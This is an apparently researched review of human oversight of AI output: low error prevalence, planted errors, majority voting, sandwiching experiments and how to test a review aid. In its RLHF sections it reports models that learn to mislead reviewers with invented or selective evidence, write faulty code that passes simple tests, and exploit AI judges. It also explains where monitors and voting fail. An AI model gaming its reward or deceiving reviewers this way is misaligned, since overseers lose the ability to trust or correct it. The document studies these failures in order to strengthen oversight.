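*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that, in fields where mistakes are costly, people could miss a larger share of an AI's errors when it makes fewer of them. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people also tend to depend more on a system after finding it reliable, though the increase is smaller than its reliability warrants. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, because a better model no longer makes the obvious ones.

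Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors and still let fewer through in total. If they checked 10,000 AI outputs and missed errors at the rates in the experiment that Kunar cites, they would miss 160 of 1,000 errors when one output in ten is wrong, and 30 of 100 when one in a hundred is. The more accurate model is still much safer, but reviewers would have to check about 143 of its outputs for each error they caught, compared with about 12 for the less accurate model.

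The total number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls, if people use the AI more. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

Reviewers are also harder to motivate when errors are rare. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A check is worthwhile to a reviewer only if the loss it can be expected to prevent is at least as large as the value of the effort. If a check takes 40p worth of effort and finds three quarters of errors, the reviewer must stand to lose at least £2.67 per missed error when one output in five is wrong. This rises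 to £53 when one in a hundred is wrong, and £533 when one in a thousand is.

No one has tested these arguments directly with AI output. In most experiments that combine people with face-matching software, half the pairs are mismatches, so the results may underestimate how many false identities people would miss at a border, where mismatches are rarer. A mismatch is also different from a software error, because the software can correctly identify a mismatch. To test the argument about reliability, researchers would have to show people the same AI errors among different numbers of correct outputs, down to perhaps one error in several hundred outputs.

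### Planting known errors

Because real threats are rare, airports also test baggage screeners with artificial ones. Software inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then displays a message saying the threat was artificial. Supervisors use the results to measure the share of these threats that each screener detects, and screeners who fall below a set standard have to take further training.

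Planted targets can also improve the search itself. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a T among similar shapes, with a target in 10% of the displays. Some then searched with 50 extra displays mixed in, each containing a target that the computer pointed out after they answered. Others had a block of extra displays halfway through. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays, with no increase in false alarms. Many other remedies had failed, including compulsory delays and eye-tracking software that showed people where they hadn't looked.

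But the benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. In a second experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os, and planting only Os improved only their search for Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often. They didn't examine more shapes.

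This suggests that training reviewers of AI output on planted errors may teach them to find only the kinds that were planted. If all the planted errors are wrong dates, reviewers may get better at checking dates but no better at spotting a bad argument. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes the related point that planted errors measure how well people detect the planted kinds of error, not the kinds nobody thought to plant.

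Planting errors can also increase false alarms. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who labelled medical images on an app. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. Among the rest, one in five showed a cancerous cell. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but wrongly flagged more healthy ones. That may be a good trade-off in cancer screening, but anyone planting errors needs to measure both misses and false alarms.

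AI companies could use the same method on their own reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a hidden security weakness in a code change, and measuring the share that gets past both AI monitors and people. The estimate would be rough unless the company planted many flaws. If reviewers caught 70 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 60% to 78%.

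Planted errors could also help show whether reviewers miss errors through inattention or lack of knowledge. A reviewer who misses a figure that plainly contradicts the source on the screen probably isn't paying attention. One who catches those contradictions but misses a false legal inference probably needs more knowledge, or help from someone who has it.

### Long runs of similar tasks

Many experiments on AI advice give people dozens of nearly identical tasks in a row. The tedium itself might cause the complacency that the researchers measure, and people who use AI less often might behave quite differently.

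Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023). They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose the occupation of the person described in each. An AI suggested an answer each time and was wrong on one in every five biographies. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

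People followed more wrong suggestions and spent less time on each biography as the series went on. In the fitted trend for the single session, the share of people accepting a wrong suggestion rose from about 47% in the first five biographies to about 60% in the last five. This is consistent with long experiments causing complacency, but people might also come to trust an AI more as they gain experience with it, whatever the schedule.

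The short sessions were meant to show whether people miss errors through inattention or lack of knowledge, but they didn't settle it. Over-reliance per person did not differ significantly between the schedules, and in one analysis it was higher with short sessions. Participants complained about having so many sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiresome. Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause.

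Their figures suggest that a long series isn't the only problem, since nearly half the people accepted a wrong suggestion at the start. Some might have chosen the same wrong occupation without the AI, but the experiment did not measure this. The objection also depends on whose work the experiment is supposed to represent. A manager who consults an AI twice a week may be more alert than these participants, but a paid online rater often judges similar answers for hours.

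## What does this mean for scalable oversight that relies on lay reviewers?

The harm from a missed error depends on how the AI's developer uses the reviewer's verdict. If a person has to approve each output before use, a missed error lets one bad output through, and later events may reveal it. If the developer uses the verdicts to score a model, missed errors make the model look better than it is. If the developer uses them to train a model, they determine what the model learns to produce.

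The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it, people rank a model's outputs, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then they adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), human judgements are also used in safety filters, benchmarks and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The same paper cites a review that found most major RLHF papers don't report how much their raters agreed.

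Evaluation can go wrong even if no model trains on the reviewers' verdicts. Suppose reviewers reject 10% of the correct answers from each of two models. Model A is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, so they reject 20% of its answers overall. Model B is wrong 25% of the time but writes more persuasively, so reviewers catch only 40% of its errors and reject 17.5% of its answers overall. Model B gets the better score, so the developer may release the less accurate model.

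### Why a missed error costs more in training

To see what training adds, suppose a model gives 70 right answers out of 100, 24 obviously wrong ones and 6 subtly wrong ones. Reviewers approve 90% of the right answers, 20% of the obviously wrong ones and 80% of the subtly wrong ones. The developer trains the model to produce the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as in the approved set, then repeats the process.

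| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 87% | 92% |
| Obviously wrong answers | 24% | 7% | 2% |
| Subtly wrong answers | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Catch rate | 68% | 50% | 32% |

The reviewers' skill doesn't change, but their catch rate falls by more than half because training removes only the errors they can see. The model improves, and most developers would be pleased with it. But anyone who measured the reviewers before training and assumed they would still catch 68% of errors would be badly wrong.

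If reviewers approved 95% of the subtly wrong answers, a higher rate than for right answers, the model's accuracy would peak at about 91% after three rounds and then fall, while approval kept rising. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same pattern in training runs with an automatic checker that made mistakes. When half the outputs accepted at the start were wrong, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout. When a tenth were wrong, both rose for as long as the researchers recorded them.

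False alarms usually do less damage in training than missed errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. That holds if the false alarms are scattered, but if reviewers regularly reject right answers that sound strange, the model will learn to avoid those answers too.

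### Evidence that training misleads reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story, and ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program. The reviewers earned more for correct verdicts.

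| Task | Change in approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Training barely changed correctness. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. On programming tasks, training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate review by people who wrote a few simple tests. The trained model produced faulty programs that passed such tests and were harder to read.

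The best-known follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), disputes what caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never received the stories. When the three researchers reran the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

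They then repeated one of the three experiments with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the pattern did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they still think the general risk is real.

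Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate reviewers with no time to read it. The reply is a weak defence of the claim that ordinary training produces this effect, since the original paper didn't mention these conditions. But a lay reviewer who can't check an answer is in a similar position. If the reward contains no information about whether an answer is true, a model can increase its reward only by sounding better. The rerun suggests that a reward based on more information can make giving correct answers the easier way to gain approval.

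Later results point in the same direction as the original paper's, though none repeats its test on people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies got the top satisfaction rating, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The paper measured the model's language, so it doesn't show how many errors readers missed.

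In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, which used AI judges, Zhou (2026) trained a small model to answer school maths problems, without showing its working, in ways that the model itself would judge correct. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. This inflation disappeared when Zhou trained the model on whether its answers were actually correct. The problem was also much smaller when the model could show its working and was usually right, because there were few wrong answers left for the judge to accept.

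Zhou cut a judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2% by making it commit to its own answer before using the one under review. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own independent answer can accept a wrong one only when its own is wrong, which happened about 7% of the time here. The same rule would protect lay reviewers far less, because the people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment got 45% of two-choice questions wrong before consulting the AI.

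### Why adding reviewers may not help

Developers often ask several people to judge the same output and take the majority verdict. If five reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, the chance that at least three of them catch a given error is

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If an aid makes each reviewer more lenient and lowers their catch rate to 40%, the majority catches only 32%.

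| Independent reviewers | Majority catches, if each catches 60% | Majority catches, if each catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

A 20-point loss for one reviewer becomes a 36-point loss for five and a 70-point loss for 25. Once each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than to catch it, adding reviewers makes the result worse.

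A different voting rule can partly fix this. Suppose each of the five lenient reviewers catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs. If the developer rejects an output when at least two of them object, the group catches 66% of errors and wrongly rejects 8% of correct outputs, better on both counts than a single reviewer. The developer has to measure both rates before setting this rule.

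These calculations assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is less likely when they all read the same aid. Suppose an aid helps with two thirds of errors, of which each reviewer then catches 80%, and misleads on the other third, of which each catches 20%. The average reviewer still catches 60%. But a majority vote of five reviewers catches 65%, instead of the 68% it would catch if their mistakes were independent, and a majority vote of 101 catches about 67% instead of 98%. The aid misleads most reviewers on the remaining third, so adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely for those errors.

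*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent reviewers a group is worth. If *n* reviewers' verdicts have an average correlation of γ, their combined vote is about as steady as that of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)γ]

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand reviewers are worth about ten.

Giving reviewers the same aid can make their judgments strongly correlated. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labelled quotations either unaided or with an AI's suggested labels highlighted. All five people agreed completely on 8% of the quotations without help and on 38% with the highlighted labels. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found that AI advice made people individually more accurate but also more alike, so they contributed less of the knowledge that only humans had. Their simulations suggest that giving each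 person different advice could preserve some of that variety.

But an aid doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, voting raised accuracy from 67.8% to 70.5% for people without AI and from 75.5% to 82.6% for people who had AI help during the task. The help seems to have removed mistakes that many people shared, leaving ones that differed from person to person. So an aid can make voting more useful by correcting common misunderstandings, or less useful by introducing new ones.

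### When people and a model did better together

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the most encouraging early result for lay oversight. The study used "sandwiching", an experimental design in which a model is more capable than the people overseeing it but less capable than experts, who can check afterwards how well the oversight worked. Participants chatted freely with a language model about multiple-choice exam questions, or about stories they had only five minutes to read.

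| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did much better than either people alone or the model alone. Participants said they cross-examined the model, for example by restarting the conversation and asking about each option separately, or by asking for a quotation and finding it in the story.

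The experiment had only five people for each task. Bowman and colleagues left out one person per task who had done far better alone than the others, since they wanted participants who lacked the model's knowledge. They also revealed the right answer after each question, feedback that real overseers would not get. They warn that the method isn't reliable enough for high-stakes use, because participants sometimes accepted false claims that the model stated confidently.

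Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and doubt that cross-examination explains the exam results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a second dataset, the gap was larger, at 3.6 against 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The difference in length doesn't prove this, since harder questions would lead to longer conversations even if questioning the model helped. The pattern didn't appear with the stories, perhaps because participants could check the model's quotations against the text.

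Simple arithmetic shows that selective deferral could have been enough. Let *k* be the share of questions that a person knows, and *m* the model's accuracy. Someone who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others will score

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

which beats the model by *k*(1 − *m*), if the model does equally well on both sets of questions. A person who knew 43% of the exam questions and guessed the rest from four options would score 57%, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did. With the model, that person would score 80%, which is more than the participants achieved.

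| Model's accuracy | Person and model together | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 80% | 15 points |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point |

The gain shrinks as models improve, because a person can correct errors only on questions they know, and a better model makes fewer of those errors. It also shrinks as people use models for harder work, which lowers *k*. Xu and colleagues found in 2026 that the person was right and the AI wrong on fewer than one question in ten. Recchia and colleagues chose topics that few of their participants knew, and the advantage over the model disappeared. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges did better than letting a modern frontier model argue for the answer it chose.

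A reviewer who can check an answer without already knowing it doesn't depend on *k* in this way. An aid is therefore more likely to stay useful if it helps people test claims than if it only helps them combine their own information with the model's.

### When the model writes its own aid

The model that wrote an answer is often the cheapest source of a checklist, explanation or list of evidence for reviewing it, as with GPT-4's checklists in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Even if such a checklist doesn't repeat the model's misunderstandings, training can bias it. If the model earns a reward when a reviewer approves its answer, and the reviewer reads its checklist first, the checklist affects the reward. Checklists that lead reviewers to the strongest parts of an answer will earn more approval than checklists that lead them to a mistake, so the model will tend to produce more of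 the first kind, whether or not it aims to deceive anyone.

One remedy is to have another model write the aid and reward that model for finding real errors. Elasky and colleagues tested separate critics with AI judges. The critics helped in three of five model pairings, mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge repeated the criticism instead of checking it. Lay reviewers could easily do the same with a critique they don't understand.

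A separate model may also share the first one's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, although only one of the judges had been used in the training. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement within a panel can't reveal an error that all its members share, and that a model trained against the panel can exploit such an error.

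Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can safely rely on a model's own argument. In their scheme, only passed checks count as evidence; reading the argument does not. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, regardless of the model's output. One of their examples is an organiser checking that a conference timetable has no clashes. The model's output can't steer the organiser away from a clash if the organiser picks at random which requirements to check and compares them with fixed records.

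Checking a random sample of requirements is more likely to catch widespread errors than isolated ones. Suppose a timetable has 20 requirements and the organiser checks ten at random. The organiser has a 98% chance of finding a violation if the timetable breaks five requirements, but only a 50% chance if it breaks one. More checks also increase the chance of rejecting a sound timetable by mistake. Someone who has an independent 5% chance of getting each check wrong would reject a perfect timetable about 40% of the time after ten checks. Someone other than the model also has to supply the list of requirements, which is difficult for a legal argument or a research paper.

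### Keeping lay reviewers or changing their role

Lay reviewers are still useful for questions about values, such as whether a reply is insulting or whether a recommendation treats people fairly. Their reactions are relevant evidence on those questions, unlike their guesses about contract law, although they can still miss facts that would change their reactions.

People may also catch errors that all the AI judges miss, as Xu and colleagues' participants did with some social manipulation, so a reviewer can be worth adding even if they are less accurate than an AI judge. The alternative to human review is often review by another AI, which a model can also learn to exploit during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a stronger AI checker reduced this exploitation in medical and scientific tasks but did not eliminate it. Human verdicts from outside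 the training process give developers another way to notice it.

The case for changing people's role is strongest where the work is hardest to judge. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to show that the next AI system is safe. They argue that this could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Training makes the remaining mistakes more likely to be ones that reviewers miss, and agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. One of their examples is an agent that names a test of secret scheming "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can tell what the test is for.

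Errors can also arise when someone combines results. Ten papers might each give some evidence that a system is safe but all rest on the same mistaken assumption about how such systems work. A reviewer could find no fault in any of them and still be far too confident that the system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues expect better training and interfaces for reviewers to help, but probably not enough, because human judgement is limited. This is an argument about professional researchers, not an experimental result. If it is right, it should apply even more strongly to lay reviewers.

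Bowkis and colleagues discuss splitting the work into smaller parts that are easier for people to check. They also describe a later stage at which people steer the research and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. But neither role avoids the difficulty entirely. Some of the smaller parts will still need expert judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues list steering research among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Someone who can't tell good results from bad ones will also struggle to fund the right projects.

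A more modest change to lay reviewers' role seems practical. They could judge questions of value, check claims against a record they can read, and report where an answer is unclear. Experts or mechanical tests would determine whether a proof or diagnosis is right. Training would then use fewer lay verdicts as rewards in subjects where the reviewers can't recognise the errors.

### How to test a review aid

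A developer who still wants lay reviewers to judge correctness can test an aid before relying on it. The test needs questions that lay people find hard but experts have settled, as Bowkis and colleagues also recommend.

1. Collect outputs from the model that people will actually review. Have experts mark each one right or wrong, and include many kinds of error. Planted errors can fill gaps, but the test should also include the model's own mistakes.

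2. Set the share of wrong outputs close to the rate expected in use. Add a second version with more errors, to show how far the results depend on that rate.

3. Assign reviewers at random to see the output alone or the output with the aid. A third group should answer the questions without any AI, to show which mistakes people would have made anyway. Give all the groups the same pay and time limit.

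4. Report the catch rate and false alarm rate separately, along with the time taken. If the aid points to particular errors, also separate the errors it mentions from those it leaves out.

5. Combine the verdicts using the voting rule that the developer plans to use, and measure how often reviewers miss the same errors.

6. Compare the result with accepting everything the AI produces.

The last comparison needs costs as well as accuracy, since accepting everything catches no errors. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, *H* is the catch rate and *F* the false alarm rate, review is worthwhile when

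*eHM* > (1 − *e*)*FA* + *T*

where *M* is the harm done by a missed error, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *T* the cost of reviewing one output. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, reviewers catch half of them and wrongly reject 5% of the rest, a false alarm costs £2 and a review costs £1. Review then pays for itself only if a missed error does more than about £44 of harm. The same calculation, with and without the aid, shows whether the aid is worth having. *M* should be higher if the verdicts will train a model.

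The test needs many reviewers at realistic error rates. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, researchers need about 390 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. If 5% of outputs are wrong, that means about 7,800 judgements per group, or 39 people judging 200 outputs each. They would need more than 39 people because verdicts from the same person tend to be similar.

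If the verdicts will serve as a reward, the developer's most important test is to train a copy of the model on verdicts from reviewers who have the aid, then measure those reviewers' catch rate on its new outputs. A version that takes less work is to generate many answers to each question, keep the one that reviewers or the reward model like best, and count how many of the chosen answers are wrong. Zhou found the same kind of failure with this selection as with training. Both versions need expert-checked answers that are never used in training, so that the developer can see whether approval is rising faster than correctness.

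The developer should repeat the whole test whenever people start using the model for harder questions and whenever the model changes, since a new model will make different errors. An aid that passes may also need testing again with the same raters a few months later, as they gain experience. Jain and colleagues' evidence display helped new reviewers but made no significant difference with a later, more experienced group.
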